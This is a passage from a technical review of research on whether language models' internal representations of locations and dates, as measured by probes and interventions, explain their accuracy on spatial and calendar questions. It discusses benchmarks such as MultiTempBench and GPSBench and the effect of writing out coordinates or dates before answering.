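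| Training routes | Probe identifies the intersection | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | Valid routes, 75% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random copying errors added at the model's error rate, was much more faithful. They concluded that the model had not recovered the street map, despite its nearly perfect probe score.

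*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a faithful map inside the random-walk model. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, these directions identified the model's position at least 90 per cent of the time.

They then edited the model's activations to check that it uses these directions. Partway through a route, when the current intersection was one move from the destination, they subtracted its direction and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct move from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they added the direction for a random intersection and never without an edit. The model also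 encodes many of the streets. After the researchers inserted the direction for an intersection and fed in a move, the activation pointed most strongly to the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets.

The model relies on more than a map to reach its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate circular code for the destination's direction, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed this code, the model still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations.

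### How the later study answers the earlier tests

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model fails because it loses track of its position, even though its map is good. The activation directions that represent its thousands of intersections overlap, with 90 per cent of their variance in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may then make a move that is legal only at that other intersection. Beckmann and colleagues apply this explanation to each of the three earlier tests.

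For the routes behind the distorted map, the start and the destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The model could therefore be many moves into a route and still far from the destination, which had almost never happened in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of these routes, although a probe could still identify the true intersection 99 per cent of the time. Forced turns lead to the same situation, since the least likely turn usually points away from the destination.

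For the compression test, the researchers examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model's activations indicated the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The test score depended instead on how hard the continuations were. It fell from 0.983 to 0.167 when the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the routes.

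Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each route improved all three results. The share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with forced turns from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports the explanation that the model loses track of the current intersection, but the last two scores are still far from perfect, so the model may have other problems too.

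The reply also covers only the model trained on random walks. By the same measures, the two models trained on shortest routes have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of the intersections in them, and moving the model to another intersection worked in most scenes for only 14.9 and 16.9 per cent of them. Yet the first of these models had found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time in the earlier study. A network can therefore answer one kind of question very well with little that resembles a map, and fail when the question changes slightly. Ordinary text about places may be more like the shortest routes than the random walks, because it repeats some facts constantly and leaves out most possible comparisons.

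A ridge regression on the random-walk model's intersection directions recovered latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, higher than any score for Llama-2, but Beckmann and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model uses these coordinates. Their interventions tested the individual intersections and the direction of the destination, and a network of linked places could supply the intersections without latitudes or longitudes.

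Xia and colleagues trained a model on an invented map, and it learned the distances and directions between pairs of places almost perfectly. After further training on routes, a nonlinear probe could decode the model's position at each step with an R² of 0.99. But when they replaced one road in a correct route with another, the model chose a usable road for its next step only 11.85 per cent of the time. It recovered better at turning points that were common in its training routes, and they concluded that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented. As in Manhattan, the cause could be a fragmented map or a failure to keep track of position on a sound one. The results can't separate the two, because Xia and colleagues did not analyse how the model uses the positions it encodes.

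## Whether clearer internal representations go with better answers

If imprecise encoding limits a model's answers, models with higher probe scores should answer better, but a higher score should make no difference if models don't use what a probe recovers. The remaining two explanations allow for a partial link between probe scores and answers. A model that fails at the calculation might order events better if it encoded their dates more precisely, but more precise dates wouldn't help it add 3,674 days to one of them. A model that answers from separate associations might show a link for one kind of question and none for another about the same places.

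A correlation between how clearly models encode dates and how well they answer questions about them wouldn't prove that clearer encoding improves the answers. Training on more text probably improves both, so the two scores could rise together even if the answers never depended on the encoded dates. Finding no correlation is easier to interpret, but only if the accuracy score measures reasoning and not whether the model answered in the right form.

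### Temporal linearity in five languages

Bhatia and colleagues looked for a link between clearer internal representations and better answers using MultiTempBench, the benchmark on which they found date fragmentation almost unrelated to accuracy in English. They started with 750 English questions, divided equally among three tasks: finding the date some time before or after another, converting a time to another time zone, and identifying how an event in a sentence relates in time to a given date. One question asks for the date and time in Athens when it is 2 a.m. on 2 March 1352 in Singapore (8 p.m. on 1 March, using today's time zones).

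The researchers translated the questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and native speakers corrected the translations. They wrote each question with four date formats, some in the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar, for a total of 15,000 questions. The models had to answer directly. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 per cent of a sample of 250.

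To measure how clearly a model encodes time, Bhatia and colleagues gave it dates from 1990 to 2024 in each language and averaged its activations for each year. The temporal linearity of the year is the R² of a linear probe that predicts the year from these averages. They computed similar scores for months and days. In a Qwen3 model, the years followed no clear order at the input. By layer 21, the English, German and Chinese years lay close to a line, while the Hausa years stayed bunched together.

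They then compared each model's overall linearity with its average accuracy on the three tasks. In the table, the amount of text is the size of each language's share of a large web collection. The last column gives the 95 per cent range for each correlation, calculated with the usual formula and assuming 19 independent models.

| Language | Web text | Correlation of linearity with accuracy | 95% range |
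|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| German | 66 GB | 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | 0.34 | −0.14 to 0.69 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.53 |

In English and Chinese, models that encoded time more clearly answered better. A correlation of 0.77 means that linearity accounts for about 59 per cent of the variance in accuracy between models. In Hausa it accounts for 1 per cent, even though accuracy varied widely, from 1.7 to 51.7 per cent. The German result is hard to interpret because the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly as high as the English one. Several of the models also come from the same families, so the uncertainty around these correlations is probably greater than calculated.

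Bhatia and colleagues also compared linearity with date fragmentation in a single regression that predicted whether an answer was correct. It covered 285,000 answers, 15,000 from each of 19 models. The predictors were linearity, the fragmentation ratio, whether the language was high-resource (English, German and Chinese) or low-resource (Arabic and Hausa), and the interactions between them. Each question and each model had its own baseline, to allow for hard questions and weak models.

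In the high-resource languages, linearity had a coefficient of 0.087 and fragmentation one of only 0.009. In the low-resource languages, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that how a model encodes the values in a date matters only once it can recognize the date's parts. Models have been trained on so little Hausa that, on this account, many cannot recognize the parts of a date in it.

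The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper doesn't state the scale of the coefficients. If they are changes in probability, an increase of one standard deviation in linearity goes with a rise of 8.7 percentage points in accuracy. If they are changes in log-odds, as is common for right-or-wrong outcomes, the same increase goes with a rise of at most about 2 points.

### What else could produce the correlation

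The regression's baseline for each model should remove much of the difference between generally strong and generally weak models, but not differences within a model. A model trained on far more English than German may encode English dates more clearly and also handle English questions better, without using the encoded dates to answer them.

The 285,000 answers make the evidence look stronger than it is, because answers from the same model in the same language share one linearity value and so aren't independent tests of whether linearity matters. The 19 models and five languages give at most 95 different values, and only 57 in the high-resource languages.

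The results for the parts of a date also fit poorly with the idea that models calculate from the values the probe decodes. How linearly a model encodes the year generally predicted accuracy best, while the month and day had weaker and less consistent links with accuracy. Yet a third of the questions are about time zones, where the year rarely matters, and date arithmetic often depends on the day. The linearity of the year may partly be a sign of how well a model handles the language in general.

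The probe also has only 35 averages to fit, one for each year from 1990 to 2024, while each activation contains thousands of numbers. A linear regression without a penalty could therefore fit the averages perfectly, whatever they encoded. The score depends heavily on the penalty and on whether the probe was tested on years it wasn't fitted to, but the description of the method covers neither.

The accuracy scores also have faults. Qwen3-14B averaged 16.8 per cent over the five languages, compared with 41.5 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-4B and 16.6 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller still. GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, averaged 20.0 per cent, while Llama-2-7b, from 2023, averaged 35.9 per cent. The larger models are very unlikely to know less about dates. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models usually write out their reasoning before answering, so many of their replies may have contained no usable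 final answer. The marking scheme had a separate category for replies that didn't attempt the question, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers.

Other scores are also odd. GPT-4o did worse in English (54.3 per cent) than in German (70.0) or Arabic (71.3), and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have identical scores in every language in the table, which looks like a copying error. If some of the variation in accuracy comes from the form of the answers, the correlations could be too low or too high, depending on which models it affected. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not change a model's encoding of time to see whether its answers changed.

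### Probing for the result of a calculation

A researcher can probe a model's activations for an input to the calculation, such as the year in a question about dates, or for the result, such as the place where a described route ends. Some link with accuracy is almost inevitable when the probe is for the result, because a model that has worked out the endpoint will probably both encode it and answer correctly.

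*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with three kinds of spatial problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. In relational problems, the model reads that B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, and has to say where E is relative to A (the answer is behind). Orientation problems give a starting direction and a series of turns. Movement problems start at the origin of a three-dimensional grid and apply moves, rotations, reflections and similar steps. Each problem had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and the model had to answer with a single token.

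An and colleagues fitted linear probes to 2,000 problems of each kind in each language and tested them on 200 others. For the instruction-trained versions of two models, the table gives the probe's R² at the best layer and the share of problems the model answered correctly.

| Problem | Language | Qwen2.5-7B, R² | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Llama-3-8B, R² | Llama-3-8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
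| Relational | English | 0.37 | 49.0% | 0.38 | 4.0% |
| | Chinese | 0.24 | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| | Arabic | 0.26 | 31.0% | 0.27 | 3.5% |
| Orientation | English | about 0 | 28.0% | about 0 | 2.0% |
| | Chinese | about 0 | 28.0% | about 0 | 2.5% |
| | Arabic | about 0 | 26.0% | about 0 | 3.0% |
| Movement | English | 0.40 | 62.0% | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| | Chinese | 0.46 | 52.5% | 0.35 | 0.0% |
| | Arabic | 0.42 | 57.5% | 0.35 | 0.5% |

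Qwen was close to chance on orientation problems, where the probe recovered nothing, and did better on movement and relational problems, where probe scores were higher. Within a single kind of problem, though, its probe scores in different languages did not predict its accuracy. On movement problems, its probe score was highest in Chinese, but so was its error rate. On relational problems, its probe scores in Chinese and Arabic were almost the same, but its accuracy differed by 16.5 points.

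The best of these probe scores, 0.46, leaves more than half the variance unexplained, whereas probes for the positions of cities reach about 0.9. The difference makes sense because a model can recall where a city is but has to work out where a new series of moves ends. These results therefore fit better with a model that often doesn't complete the calculation in a single pass than with one that encodes the answer well but fails to give it.

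Llama-3-8B's scores of 0 to 4 per cent can't reflect its spatial reasoning, since random choices among the four letters would score 25 per cent. In most cases, its first token was probably not an answer letter. Its probe scores are close to Qwen's, so anyone who overlooked this scoring problem would take Llama for a model that encodes spatial results but can't use them.

Some of Qwen's success on movement problems may also depend little on spatial reasoning. An and colleagues made the wrong options by altering the correct position. In their published example, the options are (2, 3, −1), (2, 3, 1), (−2, 3, 1) and (2, −3, 1). Qwen could find the right answer, (2, 3, 1), without reading the instructions by taking the most common value of each coordinate. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this in their task with an ant on a grid by checking that the proposed position alone gave no clue to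 the answer.

### Why the probe score falls in the last layers

In Qwen, the probe scores for relational and movement problems peaked at about layer 20 of 28 and then fell sharply. An and colleagues infer that the model builds up spatial information in its middle layers but doesn't carry it through to the answer. The fall may have a simpler explanation. The model has to answer with A, B, C or D, and the options come in random order. Once it has matched a position to a letter, it no longer needs the position, so even a model that answered every problem correctly could show the same fall.

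Their interventions provide some evidence that the middle layers matter. When they replaced activations there with those from a problem that differed by one move, the output shifted towards that problem's answer, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. They don't report how many answers changed.

They also switched off features that seemed to encode spatial information, and reported that accuracy fell by 29 per cent on orientation and 14.5 per cent on movement. The first figure can't be in percentage points, because Qwen scored only 28 per cent on orientation to begin with. As a proportion, it is a fall from about 28 to 20 per cent. Qwen was already hardly better than guessing, so we can learn little from this fall about how it tracks direction.

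### A decodable endpoint and wrong answers

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They tested models trained on both images and text on 250 written problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Each problem describes a series of steps and turns, and the model must say whether they lead back to the starting point. The researchers used a program to work out where each route ends, then fitted probes to the activation at the last token of the question.

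A linear probe on the activations of the model Emu3 correctly identified whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always choosing the more common class. Emu3 itself answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the problems correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the activations contained the information and that the failure must lie in how the model retrieves it or turns it into an answer.

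The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The problems have yes/no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 12 to 18 per cent suggests that many replies were in the wrong format. Emu3 scored 41.6 per cent on the same task in another of the paper's experiments.

The probe also classified endpoints as ahead of or behind the start, which doesn't answer whether a route returned there. The researchers had to leave out routes that ended level with the start. The remaining 126 all ended away from the starting point, so the correct answer to every one was no. A second probe is more relevant because it predicted whether the endpoint's distance from the start was above the median. It was right 76 per cent of the time for Emu3, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

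The model also probably hadn't worked out the endpoint that the probe recovered. For Emu3 and most of the other models, the probe for ahead or behind did best at the very start of the network, in what the paper calls the embedding layer. A model is very unlikely to have followed a whole route by then. More likely, the activation there contained a rough mixture of the words in the question, and the probe itself learned to weigh "forward" against "backward". The probe for distance, however, did best in late layers, where one would expect a calculated result.

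The table compares several models from the same paper by their results on the two probes and their accuracy on the route problems before any intervention.

| Model | Probe: ahead or behind | Probe: distance | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 85.7% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.9% | 83.2% | 70.7% |
| BAGEL-7B | 82.5% | 78.4% | 58.0% |
| Liquid-7B | 83.4% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
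| Chameleon-7B | 84.2% | 66.4% | 42.0% |
| Emu3 | 90.4% | 76.0% | 12–18% or 41.6% |

The most and least accurate models have nearly the same probe scores. If Emu3's accuracy is taken as 41.6 per cent, the correlation between probe score and accuracy is about zero for the ahead-or-behind probe and 0.36 for the distance probe. With only six models, even 0.36 could easily be due to chance. The accuracies come from separate runs with different settings, so this is a weak test, but the probe scores alone would not have identified Janus-Pro as the most accurate model.

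### Directions that decode poorly but matter

Zhang and colleagues' interventions give better evidence that a probe score can mislead. In each model they took the difference between the average activation for text and the average for images, which gives a direction v, and removed some or all of each activation h's component along it:

h ← h − α(h · v)v

With v scaled to length 1, α = 1 removes the component completely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about the arrangement and colours of objects by 75.7 points, from 82.2 per cent. Accuracy on a logic task rose by 2 points. Removing any of 100 random directions instead had no comparable effect.

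Probing would not have identified this direction. The activation's component along it distinguished route problems from logic problems with 54.0 per cent accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5 per cent, because the two kinds of problem use such different words that almost any direction separates them. Across the models, most of the directions that mattered in interventions also predicted poorly where a route ended.

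BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, showed the reverse. A direction from the understanding pathway distinguished the two kinds of problem 73 per cent of the time, but removing it did not harm spatial answers in particular. These comparisons mostly concern which task the model is doing, not a coordinate or a date. Still, Emneby and colleagues found that the direction that best decodes a birth year may have little effect on the answer, and these comparisons extend that finding to other models.

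### Above and below, in front and behind

A vision-language model can answer poorly about the very spatial relation that is easiest to decode from its activations. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two-option questions about where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Probes recovered left or right 85 per cent of the time, above or below 94 per cent, and in front or behind 77 per cent. The model's own answers were right 82, 59 and 31 per cent of the time, so it did only slightly better than chance on above or below, the easiest relation to decode. When the researchers replaced each photograph with a grey rectangle, accuracy on left or right fell to 49 per cent, which is about chance. Accuracy on above or below stayed at 60 per cent, so the model had not been relying on the picture. Accuracy on in front or behind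 rose from 31 to 45 per cent, which means that the picture had been leading the model to the wrong answer.

Changing the activations along the above–below direction raised accuracy from 59 to 79 per cent. This doesn't prove that the model had hidden knowledge, because the gain was almost as large with the grey rectangle (19 points, compared with 21). Liao and colleagues attribute both the gain and the high probe score to a habit of answering "above". A fixed habit can't fully explain the probe's score, because the probe had to distinguish "above" cases from "below" cases. The probe may have used the names of the objects, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it. Liao and colleagues found the same broad pattern in most of the 14 models they tested.

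### How far a probe score predicts accuracy

For questions about dates in English or Chinese, temporal linearity predicts moderately well which of two models will do better. It is a much weaker guide to how well a given model will do on a given task. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' tests, for example, probes on Llama-3-8B did well on both birth years and latitudes, but the model was much worse at comparing latitudes than birth years. Qwen's answers about orientation suggest that a probe score near zero for the result of a calculation is a better sign that a model will answer poorly, although a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in another form.

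The correlation in English is only weak evidence against the claim that encoded dates never matter, because general skill in a language could produce it. The evidence is stronger against the idea that clearer encoding is enough for better answers. That idea doesn't explain the results for Hausa, Qwen's results on movement problems in different languages, or the results for the relation between above and below in photographs.

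A direct test would be to make a model encode dates more clearly, change nothing else, and measure whether it answers more questions correctly. Bhatia and colleagues suggest realigning a model's representations of time as a possible remedy, but they did not try it. If the representations became more linear but the model did no better at date arithmetic, imprecise encoding could not be limiting its accuracy.

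## Whether writing out the coordinates or dates first closes the gap

Researchers can test where the reasoning fails without access to a model's activations. They ask the same question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with both coordinates or both dates written out before the answer. In the second case, the model no longer has to recall the values or bring them together internally. If its wrong answers become right, the fault was in retrieving or combining the values, but if they stay wrong, the fault is in the calculation.

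If the question supplies the coordinates or dates, the test isolates the calculation, because the model needs no knowledge of geography or history. If the model has to write them itself, it can also get them wrong. Full step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down intermediate results that might not fit into a single pass through its layers, so a good score with full working doesn't show whether the model needed the written coordinates or dates, or the working.

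### One question answered both ways

To answer "Is Rome north of Philadelphia?" in one word, a model has to recall both latitudes and compare them before it writes anything. The correct answer is yes, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b would probably have said no, since they usually put Philadelphia northwest of Rome in the test by Fulman and colleagues. The question is only about latitude, so the dispute over great-circle directions doesn't affect the answer.

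To answer in steps, the model first writes that Rome lies at 41.9° N and Philadelphia at 40.0° N. Each latitude is a fact about one city, of the kind encyclopedias print. The model then only has to compare the two numbers to find that Rome is farther north, and it doesn't need to rely on the popular picture of Europe and America side by side. The latitudes needn't be exact, since their combined error would have to exceed 1.9 degrees, or about 211 km, to reverse the answer.

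GPT-4 got the direction between Portland and Toronto wrong despite printing their correct coordinates, but it may not have printed them first. Fulman and colleagues' prompt asked for the direction and "nothing else", and they don't say whether the coordinates came before the direction, after it or in a separate conversation. The order matters because a model generates text in order, so nothing it writes after an answer can change that answer. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), for example, GPT-4 denied that Barack Obama was born on an even-numbered day, then gave his birthday as 4 August. It made the same mistake with Frida Kahlo, then gave her birthday as 6 July.

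### Calculating from supplied coordinates

GPSBench, the benchmark by Truong and colleagues, tests the calculation more thoroughly. It has 57,800 samples, 3,400 for each of 17 tasks, and draws on 18,196 places. Nine "Pure GPS" tasks require a calculation from given coordinates, and the other eight, called "Applied", require knowledge of real places. The table shows the scores of 14 models in per cent.

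| Track | Task | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure GPS | Smallest box around several points | 97.6 | 100.0 | 81.2 |
| | Distance | 90.6 | 99.9 | 68.2 |
| | Converting coordinate formats | 88.3 | 90.4 | 86.1 |
| | Bearing | 77.6 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| | Direction, four options | 53.6 | 70.8 | 32.4 |
| | Simplifying a route | 42.2 | 96.3 | 8.6 |
| | Converting to another map grid | 39.3 | 90.8 | 3.8 |
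| | Point part of the way along a route | 16.1 | 71.4 | 0.1 |
| | Area of a polygon | 11.0 | 53.9 | 0.0 |
| Applied | Telling apart cities with the same name | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| | Whether a city lies on a route | 86.4 | 91.7 | 80.1 |
| | Finding the city far from the others | 75.4 | 95.4 | 3.8 |
| | Grouping cities by country or continent | 74.5 | 99.7 | 21.5 |
| | Type of terrain | 62.8 | 72.6 | 20.7 |
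| | Nearest city | 59.3 | 89.6 | 0.6 |
| | Direction from names, four options | 51.8 | 87.2 | 35.1 |
| | Naming the city at given coordinates | 7.3 | 23.0 | 0.8 |

Truong and colleagues did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they turned built-in reasoning off or down for many of the models. But their instructions let models show their working, so the scores don't measure what a model can calculate in a single pass. The researchers also describe two ways of marking numerical answers, by average percentage error and by whether an answer falls within a tolerance, so a distance score of 90.6 may not be the percentage of distances that were right.

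Models averaged 67.7 per cent on the Applied tasks and 57.8 on the Pure GPS ones, and Truong and colleagues conclude that models are generally more reliable at real-world geography than at geometric computation. Two models scored higher on the Pure GPS tasks: GPT-5.1 (84.4 per cent, against 72.0 on Applied) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (76.7, against 71.7). But distance and bearing, the calculations that matter most here, were among the models' best geometric tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent on both, and GPT-4.1 scored 99.1 and 97.5. The Pure GPS average is lower because models did worse on areas, intermediate points and map grids.

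Smaller models do have trouble with the calculation itself. When given the coordinates, Qwen3-8B scored 68.2 per cent on distance and 45.1 per cent on bearing. Even GPT-4.1 failed at longer calculations. Asked for the area of a polygon in Australia, it named the right formula but skipped most of the arithmetic and gave an area 5.9 times too large. Another of its answers was marked wrong because the tolerance was a strict 0.01 degrees. Its midpoint between a Chicago neighbourhood and a town in Venezuela was about 8 km off.

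Models' knowledge of places is more uneven than their ability to calculate with coordinates. Average scores on the Applied tasks ranged from 59.6 per cent for East Asia to 75.8 per cent for North America, while scores on distance differed by less than nine points between regions. Given a pair of coordinates, the models named the right country 59 to 97 per cent of the time but the right city only 1 to 23 per cent of the time. Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, they gave the other to within 0.1 degrees only 8.3 per cent of the time. A model that has to write out coordinates from memory will therefore often start with less accurate values than those GPSBench supplies.

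### A doubtful answer key

The scores on direction seem to contradict all this. The models chose correctly among north, south, east and west 53.6 per cent of the time with coordinates and 51.8 per cent from names alone. GPT-4.1 scored only 47.5 per cent with coordinates, although a model that calculates bearings to within five degrees should nearly always pick the nearest compass point.

The answer key is more likely to be at fault than the models. One of the benchmark's examples asks for the direction from 0.06° N, 34.29° E to 40.25° N, 8.39° W, and gives the answer as west. The bearing formula gives about 321 degrees, which is 39 degrees from north and 51 from west. West is right only if one compares the difference in longitude (42.7 degrees) with the difference in latitude (40.2 degrees). Truong and colleagues sort bearings into eight sectors but offer only four options, so a northwesterly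 bearing has no matching answer. The names-only task has the same flaw, so its scores for direction between cities are uncertain too.

### Adding coordinates to questions about cities

Truong and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 their extended version of Fulman and colleagues' test, with and without the coordinates of each city. This is the closest available match to the Rome and Philadelphia example.

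| Kind of question | Questions | Names only | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical bias | 10 | 70% | 100% |
| Alignment of continents | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Proximity bias | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Rotation bias | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 22 | 40.9% | 63.6% |

With the coordinates written out first, GPT-4.1 correctly answered every question about hierarchical bias and continents. This is consistent with it having previously answered from associations between countries and continents, and is hard to explain if its problem was comparing two latitudes. But the evidence is limited, because only five answers changed from wrong to right.

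Truong and colleagues attribute the zeros to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's score of 97.5 per cent on bearings, and faulty questions could also have caused the zeros. Their sample question, as printed, asks whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, but by latitude and longitude it is southeast.

On 66 questions from MapEval, a benchmark about trips and nearby places, adding coordinates raised GPT-4.1's score from 75.8 to 81.8 per cent, a gain of four questions. Many of these questions depend on information that coordinates don't supply, such as which restaurants are near a museum.

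### Training on the calculations

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, might remove the need for supplied values or long written working. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 34,680 GPSBench examples. Its average rose from 53.1 to 57.4 per cent on the Pure GPS tasks but fell from 52.3 to 50.7 per cent on the Applied tasks.

The changes on single tasks were much larger. Accuracy rose from 8.1 to 64.6 per cent on finding the city far from the others, from 0 to 25.9 on polygon areas and from 6.4 to 25.3 on intermediate points. It fell from 99.7 to 74.5 per cent on grouping cities and from 42.5 to 22.9 on direction from names, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Truong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation and world knowledge. But accuracy also fell on computing bearings, from 90.5 to 78.2 per cent, and distances, from 97.8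 to 94.2. If the training examples contained only final answers, the model may have learned to skip steps it used to write out.

### Comparing dates after stating them

The cleanest comparison for dates is in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on people with Wikipedia biographies whose birth dates it could give 99 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 had to say which of two people was born earlier without first stating the dates, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent for those born between 1900 and 1910. In the paper's examples, it answered correctly once it had stated the dates.

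Nobody outside OpenAI knows which comparisons GPT-4 saw in training, so Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the test on small models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. These models could recall nearly every birth date. The researchers then taught them to say which of two people was born in a later month, training on half the people and testing on the rest. Models that answered directly were right 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.0 per cent for models that first wrote the two birth months. Always giving the more common answer would score 54.2 per cent.

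The difference was larger for an arbitrary ranking of 100 university subjects. Models that compared two people's subjects directly scored 53.9 per cent, barely above chance, and those that wrote the subjects first scored 99.6 per cent. Training on a mix of both kinds of example raised the score for direct answers only to 55.0 per cent. So the models could recall both subjects and could compare them once they were written, but did not learn to do both without writing the subjects first.

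Most of the errors that remained after models wrote out the date first came from recalling the date wrongly. In one run, models had to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, and they wrote the right month 91.0 per cent of the time. They answered 94.2 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 95.5 per cent they would have scored by always judging a correct month correctly and guessing on the rest.

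Newer models show the same gap in longer tasks. GPT-5 made mistakes sorting historical events at minimal reasoning effort but none at medium or high effort. But having the dates in the prompt isn't always enough for a correct direct answer. In the later *Physics of Language Models* experiment, a model had to follow a link from one person to another before reading off a birth year. The best 8-billion-parameter models were right only about half the time, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

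### Counting days with long and short working

Written reasoning helps most with calendar arithmetic. Finding the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, for example, is hard in one step but easy in several. Ten years of 365 days make 3,650 days, and the leap days of 1068, 1072 and 1076 bring the total to 3,653. That reaches 26 February 1078, with 21 days left to add. February has 28 days that year, so the answer is 19 March 1078.

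Zhang and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 models on such questions with their "thinking" mode off and on.

| Model | 3,674 days, off | 3,674 days, on | 11,022 days, off | 11,022 days, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7% | 59.7% | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 81.8% | 2.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.4% | 88.1% | 0.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.9% | 89.6% | 14.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% | 82.7% | 7.5% | 80.3% |
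| Qwen3-235B | 32.2% | 52.5% | 8.7% | 45.4% |

The models already wrote roughly 200 to 400 words on these questions with thinking off, and typically several thousand with it on, so this compares short working with long. The starting date was on the page in both cases, so its presence alone can't explain the gain, which must come from working through more steps in writing or from checking them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest model's ceiling of about 50 per cent to its limited ability to represent calendar rules. That seems unlikely, because all five smaller models in the same family did better on the same questions. A reasoning mode does not guarantee success either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, scored 98.8 per cent when the interval was in years and months but 3.3 per cent when it was 3,674 days. Its reasoning on the 3,674-day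 questions averaged only about 170 words.

Some apparent calculation errors come from uncertainty about what answer is expected. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, eight examples of the same type, with answers but no working, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on naturally worded time problems from 10.2 to 51.8 per cent. Giving the calendar rules and the required format to GPT-5-nano, which reasons before it answers, did not improve its score (73.2 per cent without them and 73.0 with them). GPT-5-nano had particular trouble with the hour skipped when clocks go forward.

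A model can also carry out every step correctly but answer the wrong question. In an example from *GPO* (2025), a model was told that it was 1 September 2021 a week ago and asked for the date 24 hours later. Today would be 8 September, so the correct answer is 9 September. The model added a day to 1 September instead and answered 2 September.

Reasoning models have made similar progress on direction but have not become fully reliable. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025) tested 28 models, including OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and o4-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, on short scenarios built from templates. Even the reasoning models could not reliably give the right direction on every question. All 28 models are now old, and there seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on calculating distance or direction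 from supplied coordinates.

### Handing the calculation to a tool

If the remaining errors are in the calculation, running code should remove them. Miao and colleagues found that their code-running system removed most of these errors in calendar conversion. The model still has to work out what the code should calculate, and it can get that wrong too.

Schneider, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a database of distances between Australian towns. This eliminated its errors on the 20 questions about the distance between two named towns. The result is weak evidence about GPT-4's reasoning, since the database already held the answers.

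Their hardest 20 questions named three towns and asked for a fourth that is about as far from the third as the first two are from each other. With the same database, GPT-4 failed to write a query that returned an answer to any of them. After the researchers gave it a query template, it answered all 20 correctly. It had lacked a plan for combining two lookups, not the distances or the arithmetic.

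### What written steps reveal about the activations

If a model compares two latitudes correctly after writing them out, then neither a general inability to compare latitudes nor too imprecise knowledge of their values explains its failure when answering directly. The result doesn't show whether the model runs out of layers or never uses its encoded positions when answering directly, because writing the values out would help in either case.

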